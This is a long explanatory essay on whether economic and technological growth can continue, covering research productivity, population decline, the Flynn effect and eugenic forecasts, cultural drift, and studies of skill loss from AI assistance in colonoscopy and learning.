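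Spreading into space would not solve the problem. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody could leave the Earth now and reach most of it in 8,200 years. Suppose people expanded in every direction at the speed of light through evenly spread resources. After t years, the volume they had reached would be proportional to t³ and growing at a rate of 3/t a year. That is 2% after 150 years but only 0.3% after 1,000, so territory could not keep up with 2% growth for long.

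One objection is that output measures value, and people can value a better song or medicine that uses no more atoms than the old one. Roodman agrees that, in theory, output therefore has no absolute natural limit, but he thinks this makes little practical difference. Sustaining 2% growth would require an extraordinary rise in value per atom. Karnofsky's argument is strong because the numbers are so extreme that large errors hardly matter. At 3% a year, output would reach the same multiple in about 5,500 years, and at 1% in about 16,300.

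The growth rate must therefore fall eventually, even if it rises first. Faster growth would reach the limit sooner. At 10% a year, output would reach the same multiple in about 1,700 years. Hanson's next growth mode and Roodman's explosion are both compatible with Karnofsky's argument, as long as they end.

Slowing growth does not have to end in collapse. *Melancholy Hues* (Naudé, 2023) accepts that growth cannot continue indefinitely and argues that societal collapse is inevitable. The claim about collapse needs separate evidence, for example that people are damaging something they cannot replace, because an economy can also approach a ceiling gradually and stay there. Output could also keep growing by a fixed amount each year. If that amount were 2% of today's output, output would be only 165 times as large after 8,200 years.

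The argument also doesn't establish when growth would reach a limit. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, as Naudé recalls. But famine deaths fell from about 50 per 100,000 people per decade in the 1960s to about 0.5 in the 2010s, partly because of fertiliser and trade. Ehrlich was right that the Earth can feed only a finite number of people, but he badly misjudged how close that limit was. At 2% growth, world output would reach a ceiling of a thousand times its present level in about 350 years, and a ceiling of a trillion times its present level in about 1,400 years.

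## Testing whether research can keep its pace

Technology could stop advancing long before it reached physical limits, and without any disaster. If each improvement takes more research than the last, progress slows unless research effort keeps growing. So far that effort has grown because the population grew and a larger share of people went into research. But the world's population may begin to shrink this century, and the share cannot rise forever.

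### What one researcher's work yields

Economists split the growth of technology into two factors:

growth rate of A = research productivity × research input

Here A is total factor productivity, or a narrower measure such as crop yield. Suppose 100 researchers raise wheat yields by 2% a year, and fifty years later it takes 1,000 researchers to do the same. Yields are growing as fast as before, but research productivity has fallen by 90%.

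*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research input by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that rising salaries would not count as more research. In the United States, this input rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth in total factor productivity slowed. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of about 41, halving roughly every 13 years.

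National figures could mislead if researchers were spreading out over more products. An economy with twice as many products needs twice as many researchers to improve each one at the old rate, even if nobody's work has become harder. So Bloom and his co-authors also looked at single products. Keeping computer chip density doubling at the same rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research on corn and soybean seed rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, but yields grew no faster. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

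These falls alone don't measure how hard progress has become, because some fields advanced much further than others. Chip density doubled about every two years, or grew about 35% a year with continuous compounding, while research on chips grew about 7% a year. Each 1% rise in density therefore made the next one only about 0.2% harder. For the whole economy, Bloom and his co-authors estimate that each 1% rise in technology makes the next about 3% harder. Economists call this number β, and the long-run forecast depends heavily on it.

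### Four challenges to the measurement

*Should-Read*, a post by the think tank Equitable Growth, questions the use of steady percentage growth as the benchmark. The first doubling of chip density after 1971 added a few thousand transistors to a chip, while a doubling in the 2010s added billions. Counted in transistors, each researcher's yearly contribution rose more than 100,000-fold. This is a fair objection to calling research "harder", but it does not show that exponential growth can continue. Percentages are the right measure if people care whether incomes will keep doubling.

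Some of the fall may come from a decline in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this average has dropped substantially as the profession has grown. Suppose the first 100 researchers have ten ideas each a year and the next 300 have four each. Quadrupling the profession then raises output from 1,000 ideas to 2,200, but ideas per researcher fall from 10 to 5.5 even though ideas have not become harder to find. This effect would end once the share of people in research stopped rising, but so would the boost that the rising share has been giving to growth.

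*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), is the most direct recent challenge to the view that ideas are getting harder to find. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, their data span more than four decades and cover every American nonfarm business with employees. They find that patents per unit of research input have risen, and that a firm's patenting is still about as strongly correlated with growth in its output per worker as before. But after controlling for patents, average firm growth has declined.

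A firm can split one idea into several patents, so a higher count need not mean more ideas. But the steady link between patents and productivity suggests that the average patent has not simply come to contain less. If Fort and her co-authors are right, something other than the supply of ideas is holding back growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may be "harder to sell". A better technique raises national productivity only if customers and workers move to the firms that use it, or if other firms copy it. This challenge doesn't affect the results for chips and crops, which don't depend on patents or sales, but it does suggest that the economy-wide β of 3 may be too high.

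Kluppel and Knott (2023) accept that research productivity has declined but attribute the decline to causes that firms or governments might be able to reverse. They expect that until someone does, it will take ever more research just to maintain the recent low growth rate.

### Huebner's peak in 1873

The outlook would be worse if the decline had begun much earlier. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, the physicist Huebner (2005) took 7,198 events since the Middle Ages from a reference work on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. The curve he fitted to the results peaks in 1873. Patents granted to US residents, divided by the US population, peaked in 1916.

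Huebner assumed that innovation per head follows a bell curve, adjusted for population growth, and treated the total innovation under the curve as the economic limit of technology. He calculated that the world had reached 85% of this limit in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. He suggested that people might instead be reaching the limits of the human brain.

One critic in Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) calls the list of events behind Huebner's figures arbitrary. In the same article, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler proposes that historians instead track capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computing, some of which have grown exponentially and some of which have not. In defence of the list, the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Huebner's figures correlate at 0.865 with those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*.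 The correlation makes the list look less arbitrary, but both lists could favour older events, whose importance has had more time to become clear.

World population is also a poor divisor. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, points out that people who produce innovations have become a smaller share of humanity. Populations grew fastest in poor countries, where few people had the schooling or equipment to invent. Huebner's patent series avoids this problem, but later data weakened his argument. By 2019, US residents were receiving about 500 patents per million people a year, well above the 1916 peak. Changes in patent law account for some of that rise and make the earlier decline equally hard to interpret.

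Even a real decline in innovation per head would not imply a limit to total progress. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. If a fixed population makes 1 unit of progress in the first century, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, its yearly progress falls towards zero, but its total progress eventually passes any level. Huebner chose a curve with a finite total, so his limit is largely an assumption.

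### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that scientific papers and patents had become much less disruptive. They studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index, which depends on whether later work cites a paper alone or together with the older work it built on:

CD = (later works citing only the paper − later works citing both) / (all later works citing the paper or its references)

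Suppose six later works cite only the paper, two cite both the paper and its references, and two cite only the references. The index is then (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1, and one that increases interest in them scores close to −1. In the physical sciences, the average score fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010.

A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because no later paper can be counted as also citing its references. *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes a critique by Holst and his colleagues, who checked random samples of the papers and patents that scored 1 and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents had references the databases had missed. Such errors have become rarer over time, and without them most of the decline disappears. In an invented example, correctly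 recorded papers always average 0.05. If 30% of early papers and 2% of recent ones lack their references, the average falls from 0.34 to 0.07 with no change in science.

*The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) challenges the patent result on similar grounds. The data omit citations to patents granted before 1976, so patents granted soon after that appear to build on less earlier work than they did.

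Park and his colleagues reply that the critics used a different database with nearly three times as many papers without references, and that the decline still appears in simulations and under other measures. Until the two sides agree on clean data, the size of the decline is too uncertain to support a forecast. Park's team also found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same each year while the total grew enormously. That would fit Bloom's account of rising effort and steady results.

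### A model of idea production

A simple model turns these findings into forecasts:

growth rate of A = θ × L × A^(−β)

L is research input, and θ measures how effective research is, apart from the difficulty of the remaining ideas. When β is above zero, ideas become harder to find as A rises.

If L grows at a steady rate n, A can grow steadily only if L × A^(−β) stays constant. L must therefore grow β times as fast as A, so A's long-run growth rate is n/β. With β = 3, technology grows by 1% a year in the long run only if research input grows by 3% a year.

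If research input shrinks at rate η instead, then L = L₀e^(−ηt), where L₀ is today's input. Moving all the terms in A to one side gives:

A^(β−1) dA = θL₀e^(−ηt) dt

Integrating from today's level, A₀, gives:

(A^β − A₀^β)/β = θL₀(1 − e^(−ηt))/η

Today's growth rate is g = θL₀A₀^(−β). Multiplying both sides by β and dividing by A₀^β therefore gives:

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (βg/η)(1 − e^(−ηt))

The term e^(−ηt) shrinks towards zero, so technology approaches a final level:

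final A = A₀ × (1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

With β = 3 and both g and η at 1%, the expression in brackets is 4, and its cube root is about 1.59. Technology would never rise more than about 59% above today's level, and it would get halfway there in about 49 years. If research input shrank by only 0.5% a year, the limit would be about 91% above today's level, and technology would get halfway there in about 86 years.

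There is a simpler way to see why progress stops. As with the fading effort in Bostrom's sand analogy, the total is finite: research input that shrinks by 1% a year adds up to only 100 years of research at today's rate. If R is the total amount of future research, measured in years of today's effort, then:

(final A / A₀)^β = 1 + βgR

Preventing stagnation in this model requires a much larger R, a higher θ or a lower β. If the population did not decline, R would grow without limit, and so would technology. Growth would still become very slow, since with a constant research input technology would take a thousand years to reach 3.1 times its present level.

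### The Empty Planet and the Expanding Cosmos

Economists long assumed that population would grow or level off. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if it falls for ever. In his model everyone has some chance of producing an idea, so research input rises and falls with population. He describes two possible outcomes, an "Empty Planet" in which living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero, and an "Expanding Cosmos" in which both keep growing exponentially.

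Jones estimates that income would level off at 60% to 90% above today's if productivity grew by 1% a year at first and population shrank by 1% a year. The higher figure assumes some duplication among researchers working at the same time and a lower β, the degree to which ideas become harder to find. Even if β were zero, income would level off at only about 2.7 times today's. A falling population therefore ends growth even in models where growth could otherwise last forever.

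The Empty Planet can result from ordinary family decisions. Parents in the model value children for their own sake but ignore the ideas those children might give everyone else, so they have fewer than would be best for their own descendants. Jones finds that waiting too long to correct this can make the population decline permanent. Once knowledge is large relative to the population, extra people add so little to it that even a planner who counted their ideas would let the population shrink. In his main example, society passes that point when productivity growth falls below about 0.1% a year. Most growth would have ended by then, so governments would have a long time to respond before that point.

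In the model, knowledge is never lost. Jones notes that if it were lost at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall instead of levelling off. The losses in Tasmania and the trouble with Fogbank suggest that this is a real danger for a shrinking population, which would have fewer specialists to maintain each technique.

### How soon population might fall

The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would rise from a little over 8 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. A population shortage is therefore unlikely to stop technological progress this century. If research input stays at its present level until 2100 and then falls by 1% a year, the total will equal about 175 years of research at today's rate, and with β = 3 the final level will be 1.84 times today's. Delaying the decline until 2100 raises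 the final level less than one might hope, because much of the extra research goes into ideas that are harder to find.

The projections may be too high, since they assume that birth rates will recover somewhat in the countries where they are lowest. In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that the peak will probably give way to a long, steep decline. They count 26 countries where women's lifetime average has fallen below 1.9 children, and none has returned to the replacement level of about 2.1. A worldwide average of about 1.55 would eventually shrink the population by roughly 1% a year, as in the worked example. At that rate, ten billion people would become about half a billion in 300 years.

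Spears and Geruso think population decline would be a loss. A larger population makes more discoveries, as Kremer assumed, and makes it worthwhile to develop products that only a few people need. A smaller population would put less pressure on the environment, but the decline would come too late to do much about climate change.

The lack of a rebound in birth rates so far is fair evidence about the next few decades but weak evidence about the next few centuries. In the 1930s, yearly birth rates fell below replacement in several European countries and many observers expected depopulation, but the post-war baby boom soon followed. Groups that have many children could also become the majority. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where women had more than seven children on average in recent decades. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of people belonged to such groups and that their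 numbers grew by 2% a year while everyone else's fell by 1%. They would be the majority after about 150 years. This assumes that most of their children stay in the group and have large families too, but fertility has so far fallen in almost every society that became richer. Jones also notes that population could grow despite low birth rates if people stopped dying of old age.

### Finding more researchers

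Research input can grow while population falls if more people become researchers. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights a calculation that temporary changes, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research, produced about 1.7 points of the 2% yearly growth in American income per person since the 1950s. Only about 0.3 points came from population growth, which could in principle continue indefinitely.

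These changes are temporary because they have an upper limit, but it may be far away. UNESCO counted about 9 million full-time researchers in 2018, just over one person in a thousand. If the population stayed constant and the number of researchers grew by 3% a year, they would make up 2% of the population in about 95 years. If the population fell by 1% a year, researchers' share of it would have to grow by about 4% a year for their number to keep growing by 3%, and would reach 2% in about 70 years.

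Many of the most able people have also had no chance to do research. Jones asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from inventing. New researchers from these groups need not be less able than existing ones, so Ekerdt and Wu's concern about falling average ability applies less to recruiting them than to expanding research in general.

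The table applies the model to several possible futures, with β = 3 and current growth of 1% a year.

| Research input | Level of technology compared with today |
|---|---|
| Falls by 1% a year from now | Approaches 1.59 |
| Stays constant until 2100, then falls by 1% a year | Approaches 1.84 |
| Doubles at once, then falls by 1% a year | Approaches 1.91 |
| Quadruples at once, then falls by 1% a year | Approaches 2.35 |
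| Stays constant for ever | 3.1 after 1,000 years and still rising |
| Grows by 3% a year | Keeps growing by 1% a year |

Finding four times as many good researchers would be a major achievement, but progress would still level off, only later and at a higher level. Machines that could do research would make a bigger difference, because their number would not depend on birth rates.

### Gordon and Cowen against Mokyr

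Some economists think the best inventions are already behind us. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine transformed daily life in ways that can happen only once. Airliners fly no faster today than in the late 1950s. He estimates that American total factor productivity grew about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.4% a year from 2004 to 2014. He also expects an ageing population, stalled progress in education, inequality and public debt to slow growth.

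Tyler Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) makes a similar diagnosis but is more hopeful. He argues that Americans had grown used to easy gains from free land, educating bright but unschooled children, and a few great inventions. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the debate, points out that Cowen describes a temporary phase, while Gordon predicts an end to growth.

Mokyr argues on the economics site VoxEU that "the best is still to come". The easy discoveries may already have been made, but better instruments help scientists make harder ones and open fields that nobody could study before. Improved microscope lenses in the 1820s helped lead to the germ theory of disease. X-ray crystallography, which dates from 1912, helped scientists discover the structure of DNA forty years later. Researchers now have gene sequencers and powerful computers, and they can search almost all published knowledge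 in seconds.

He adds that inventions create new problems, which keep up demand for further invention. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and the nitrogen fertiliser that helped prevent famines now pollutes water. This is a good reason to expect people to keep wanting research, but some of that research will only restore what they had before, as when a new antibiotic replaces one that no longer works.

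The argument about instruments is stronger, though the measured value of β already includes their effect. Better tools make research easier as technology advances, the loss of easy discoveries makes it harder, and β measures the net effect. Bloom and his co-authors studied decades in which researchers acquired electron microscopes, computers and gene sequencers, and research productivity still fell. New tools would have to help much more than those did to reverse that trend. They might, since the yield of a new instrument is hard to predict, but the examples from before 1950 can't show that they will. Even if better tools suddenly made research ten times as effective, technology would level off at 3.1 times today's level, assuming β = 3 and a research input that shrinks by 1% a year.

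American output per hour grew by between 2% and 3% in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the 1.2% a year that Gordon forecast for 2015 to 2040. Two years are weak evidence against a 25-year forecast, because growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next. Growth also sped up between the mid-1990s and 2004, as businesses adopted computers and the internet, but then slowed again. Investment in equipment, as well as better technology, can raise output per hour.

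### Creative destruction and what could stop it

The three winners of the 2025 economics prize explain in different ways why growth became sustained. Mokyr argues that it did so once people understood why their techniques worked, and practical problems in turn led scientists to new questions. He also thinks growth required craftsmen skilled enough to build what scientists imagined, and a society willing to accept change.

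In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model of creative destruction, firms invest in research because a firm that improves a product takes the market from its rivals and earns high profits until another firm improves on its work. If each improvement raises productivity by 10% and each industry gets one every five years on average (invented figures), productivity grows by about 1.9% a year. The economy as a whole grows smoothly even though individual firms rise and fall.

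Firms also spend less on research when they expect rivals to overtake them. If an improved product earns $10 million a year, the interest rate is 5% and there is a 5% chance each year that a rival replaces it, the improvement is worth 10/(0.05 + 0.05), or $100 million. If the yearly chance of replacement is 20%, it is worth only $40 million. Firms may do too little research because later inventors benefit from their discoveries without paying, or too much because some of their profit is taken from the previous leader. A government can therefore raise or lower growth through patents, research subsidies and competition policy.

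The basic model assumes that the same amount of research keeps producing the same percentage growth, so β is zero. The evidence from chips and crops counts against that assumption. The model explains why firms compete to invent, but it gives no reason to think they can make up for ideas becoming harder to find or a shrinking supply of researchers.

Sustained growth could also end if institutions get worse. The Nobel Prize account warns about dominant companies that block new rivals, restrictions on academic freedom, barriers that keep knowledge from spreading between countries, and the vested interests behind Cardwell's Law. Governments can counter some of these threats by enforcing competition law and helping workers change jobs rather than protecting their old jobs.

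Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* compares ideas to oil. People have always found new ways to reach more oil, but they haven't found new ways of generating ideas as quickly as they used to. Better funding and freer competition might help, and would work sooner than a rise in births, because a child born today won't do research for more than twenty years. But in the model, permanently doubling the effectiveness of research would have the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. With research input still falling by 1% a year, it would raise the final level of technology from 1.59 to 1.91 times today's.

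## Checking claims that human ability is declining

A steady number of researchers will not sustain progress if each generation is less able than the last. Scientists have predicted this decline since the nineteenth century, and some of their predictions were precise enough to test. Claims about inherited ability need different evidence from claims about culture and institutions, which can change much faster.

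### Lankester's sea squirts

In *Degeneration*, a lecture printed in 1880, the British zoologist Ray Lankester argued that natural selection can make an animal more complex, leave it as it is or make it simpler. He called the last outcome degeneration and thought it likely wherever food and safety became easy to get. One of his examples was the barnacle, which swims freely when young, then fixes its head to a surface, loses its sight and uses its legs only to kick food towards its mouth. His boldest example was the sea squirt, a leathery, bag-shaped animal that filters seawater. Its larva looks like a tadpole and has a nerve cord, a stiff rod along its back and an eye inside its brain, but the rod and the eye disappear as it grows up.

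Lankester then turned to people, writing that Rome had degenerated after it became rich and that modern Europeans were "as likely to degenerate as to progress". His evidence was that they had not surpassed Greek sculpture and still believed many foolish things. He also claimed that Fuegians, Bushmen and Aboriginal Australians descended from more cultivated ancestors, which reflected the racial prejudice of his time more than any record of those ancestors. He proposed science as the remedy, because people, unlike sea squirts, can find out what makes them decline.

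Biologists still accept that evolution often simplifies animals, especially parasites. Genetic comparisons also confirm that sea squirts are close relatives of vertebrates, although neither group descends from the other. But biologists have dropped Lankester's rule that embryos pass through the forms of their ancestors, and they no longer rank simple animals as lower.

His analogy with civilisation is much weaker. Barnacles became simpler because the simpler ones left more offspring over very many generations, while Rome declined in a few centuries. For human intelligence to fall through the same kind of selection, less intelligent people would have to keep having more surviving children than others.

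### The forecast that intelligence would fall

Between the world wars, many researchers believed that human ability was declining. Less educated parents had larger families, and intelligence seemed to be partly inherited, so these researchers concluded that average intelligence must be falling. In 1937 the psychologist Raymond Cattell predicted a drop of about 3 IQ points per generation. IQ is a scale on which the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

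The best test of this claim came from Scotland. According to *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence*, the Eugenics Society was one of two bodies that urged researchers to test every 11-year-old in the country, out of fear that intelligence was declining. The researchers tested 87,498 children in 1932 and gave the same test to another 70,805 in 1947. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* reports that the second group included about 94% of the pupils born in 1936. The average score rose from about 34.5 to 36.7 out of 76, or roughly 2 IQ points. Cattell repeated his test of Leicester children in 1949 and found a rise of about 1 point.

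The forecast was based on a real pattern, since children from large families did score lower on average. But a survey of schoolchildren leaves out adults who have no children. Suppose that 60 of 100 lower-scoring adults have three children each and the other 40 have none, while 90 of 100 higher-scoring adults have two each and the other 10 have none (invented figures). Both groups have 180 children, yet the lower-scoring children in the survey will come from larger families. An American study in 1962 found a pattern of this kind, because people with very low scores were the most likely to remain childless.

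Before anyone had tested them, these forecasts helped to justify terrible policies. Eugenicists argued that the nation would decline unless the state stopped "unfit" people from having children. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Many of the victims were poor or disabled. Those policies would have been wrong even if scores had fallen, but the failed prediction is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of this kind.

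### What rising scores measure

The Scottish result was an early case of the Flynn effect, the rise in test scores during the twentieth century. James Flynn noticed that people who took both an old and a new version of an IQ test scored higher on the old one, because it was scored against an earlier, lower-scoring generation. He calculated that Americans gained about 14 points, or 3 a decade, between 1932 and 1978, and later studies found similar gains in most of the world, as the magazine Reason recounts.

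*The secular trend of intelligence test scores* reports that the average score in Denmark rose from 100 for men born in 1940 to 108.9 for men born in 1980. Changes in education, height and family size accounted for much of the rise. Scores also became less spread out, as the standard deviation fell from 15 to 12.2. If they followed a bell curve, scores two standard deviations below average rose by 14.5 points, while those two standard deviations above average rose by only 3.3. Research depends heavily on people near the top, so it may have benefited less than the rise in the average suggests.

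The gains can't all be gains in intelligence. At 3 points a decade, the average person of a century ago would score about 70 today, a common cut-off for intellectual disability, yet people of that generation ran factories and developed quantum mechanics. Flynn thought that schooling and modern work had taught people to reason about abstract categories, which raises their test scores. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* passes on a similar warning that higher scores do not make younger people "smarter" in practice. By the same reasoning, falling scores don't necessarily show that intelligence is declining.

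### Brothers in Norway

Norway's army tests nearly all young men, and their average score rose from 99.5 for those born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Some researchers suspected that better schools and food had been hiding a genetic decline and had now stopped raising scores. *By their words ye shall know them* defends a version of this idea, in which selection lowers inherited intelligence while better environments raise scores.

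Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested the genetic explanation by comparing brothers. If scores fell because less able parents were having more children, the fall would appear between families but not within them, since full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents. The comparison also tests whether immigration caused the fall. They found that scores rose and then fell within families too.

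Estimates of how much of the fall occurred within families depend on the method. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, reports that a simple comparison of brothers showed a much smaller decline than the comparison between families. The two results matched only after the researchers restricted the data to families whose first two children were boys and made three corrections, one of them for low scorers who were missing from the later records. The claim that genes contributed almost nothing depends on those corrections, but even the simple comparison showed a decline that inheritance could not explain.

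Lower-scoring Norwegian men also had fewer children than others, which is the opposite of what the genetic explanation requires. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* describes a strong pattern of the same kind among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967. The pattern may differ for women. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that education and number of children are linked in opposite directions for men and women in Estonia and the Nordic countries.

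Bratsberg and Rogeberg could not say which change in the environment was responsible, and the test itself may explain part of the decline. The Norwegian army has used the same questions since 1954. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the decline came mainly from the word and number questions and did not reflect a fall in general ability. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions two likely reasons: some of the vocabulary is out of date, and young people now use digital tools for arithmetic. A conscript who knows as many words as his father did, but different ones, will score lower. In Denmark, a sudden drop of 1 point coincided with a new test format.

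### Genes in Iceland

The most direct evidence of a genetic decline comes from *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gave each of about 130,000 Icelanders a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many DNA variants linked to staying longer in education. The score explained 3.74% of the differences in schooling. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men 0.054 fewer, mainly because they started families later.

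The average score therefore fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade between people born in 1910 and those born in 1990. One standard deviation went with 3.8 IQ points, so the measured decline was worth 0.038 points a decade. Kong and colleagues also estimated what would happen if all the relevant variants together explained 30% of the differences in schooling and behaved like the ones they had measured:

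0.038 × (30 / 3.74) = 0.30 IQ points per decade

Over a century, the measured trend amounts to a loss of less than half an IQ point, and the extrapolated trend to a loss of 3 points, which is what the Flynn effect added in a decade. Even the smaller figure may be too high. Some of the same researchers showed in 2018 that parents' genetic variants affect their children's schooling even when the children do not inherit them, so part of the link between the score and IQ comes from upbringing. Kong and colleagues also stress that the direction of selection depends on social conditions and could change, though they think the effect would be profound if it lasted for many centuries.

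### Whether brains have shrunk

According to *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities*, the average human brain has shrunk by about 10%, or 100 to 150 millilitres, over the past 10,000 years. *Shrunken Social Brains?* adds that smaller bodies do not fully explain the change. Other researchers doubt that it happened. In 2022 the anthropologists Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data behind a claim that brains shrank about 3,000 years ago and found no reduction.

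The early samples are small. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 millilitres for people of the late Old Stone Age, based on 29 skulls. If, to use invented figures, men's brains were 140 millilitres larger than women's and 70% of the skulls were male, the sample would overstate the true average by 28 millilitres. That could explain part but not all of the apparent shrinkage.

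Even the full 10% would be poor evidence of a decline in ability. It equals about one standard deviation, and among people alive today, someone whose brain is that much smaller scores only about 3 or 4 IQ points lower on average. People also invented farming, writing and science during the same 10,000 years.

### Hanson on cultural drift

Norms and institutions can get worse even if people stay just as intelligent. Robin Hanson, who proposed the sequence of growth modes, argues in *What If Culture Is Unstable?* that this may be how civilisations fall. In his account, small, poor societies compete with their neighbours, so those with harmful customs tend to disappear. A society that becomes large and rich faces less competition, and its customs start to change with fashion. Since most possible customs work badly, this drift eventually causes a slow collapse.

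Hanson thinks the modern world is especially exposed to cultural drift. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises his argument that cultures have merged, leaving far fewer to choose between, that activists and elites change them faster, and that hardly any die out. He sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign of trouble.

A simple model illustrates the argument. Let x be the distance between a society's customs and the ones that would work best. In each generation, fashion adds a random step of typical size 1, and selection removes a fraction s of the distance. The typical distance then settles at:

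x = 1 / √(1 − (1 − s)²)

If selection removes 10% per generation, x settles at about 2.3. If it removes 1%, x settles at about 7.1, and without selection x grows indefinitely. The outcome depends on s and on the size of the steps, and nobody has measured either for a real society.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that Hanson judges the future by his own culture's values. It argues that if fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish replace liberal societies, as Hanson expects, then selection is working. This counts against calling the outcome a failure, but it matters less for technology, because Hanson also expects several centuries with very little innovation.

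Hanson's argument is weaker for the parts of culture closest to technology. Firms and laboratories still compete and copy one another's successes, so selection among their methods remains strong. Merging cultures also helps preserve techniques, because in Henrich's model of small, isolated groups, a skill survives more easily when more people can learn from one another. Drift may well affect family size and other customs that are hard to vary within one society, but falling birth rates alone don't show that institutions are getting worse at producing knowledge.

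### Skills that people hand over to machines

People may also lose skills when machines do the work for them. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can point out likely ones on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors in Poland performed without AI after they had begun using it regularly. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, the HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

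A comment published with the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of such a loss, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). The Hospitalist notes that detection fell at every centre, though by very different amounts. But the number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, and in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that this heavier workload could explain the result. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before AI was introduced, so either the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too.

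Randomised experiments avoid this problem, though they mostly test learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish secondary-school pupils a chatbot while they practised mathematics. They did 48% better in practice than pupils without the chatbot, but 17% worse in a later exam that nobody could use it for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. Both experiments show that AI can impede learning a skill, which could matter more in the long run than experienced doctors losing skills they already have.

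Society can be better off even when individuals lose skill. In an invented example, doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they have AI, in 34% with it, and in 22% when it fails after they have come to rely on it. Patients are better off overall if the AI works more than half the time. But if it failed everywhere at once, every hospital would drop to 22%, and there might be few doctors who remember how to do better. People also need some skill of their own to notice when a machine is wrong.

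### How large a decline would have to be

A fall in average ability affects research mainly by reducing the number of highly able people. Suppose that only people with an IQ above 130 can do useful research, a crude assumption that favours the pessimists. On a bell curve, that is about 2.3% of the population. A 1-point fall in the average would shrink this group by about 15%.

Education could offset a much larger fall. Only about 0.12% of the world's people are researchers, so getting everyone above the cut-off into research would multiply the number of researchers by about 19. To cancel that gain, average IQ would have to fall by about 15.5 points. The table shows how long that fall would take with a constant population.

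| Trend, if it continued everywhere | Points lost per decade | People above 130 after a century | Time to lose 15.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic genetic trend, as measured | 0.038 | 6% fewer | About 4,100 years |
| Icelandic genetic trend, extrapolated | 0.30 | 39% fewer | About 500 years |
| Norwegian test scores, men born 1975–1989 | 2.1 | 98% fewer | About 75 years |

The decline in Norway lasted about 14 birth years, came mainly from two kinds of question and had stopped by the early 1990s cohorts. A decline that fast would matter if it were a real loss of ability and went on for generations. Before treating a fall in scores as a serious threat to progress, we would need to see it in many countries, on tests whose questions had not become outdated, and among the kind of people who become researchers.

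Population growth would not quite offset the extrapolated Icelandic trend. If world population peaks at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, there will be about 25% more people than today, but after sixty years of that trend the share above 130 would be about 25% smaller, leaving about 6% fewer such people. Once the population began to fall, falling ability would add to the decline in research input. If it made research input shrink by 1.5% a year instead of 1%, the limit on technology in the model of idea production, with β = 3, would drop from 1.59 to 1.44 times today's level.

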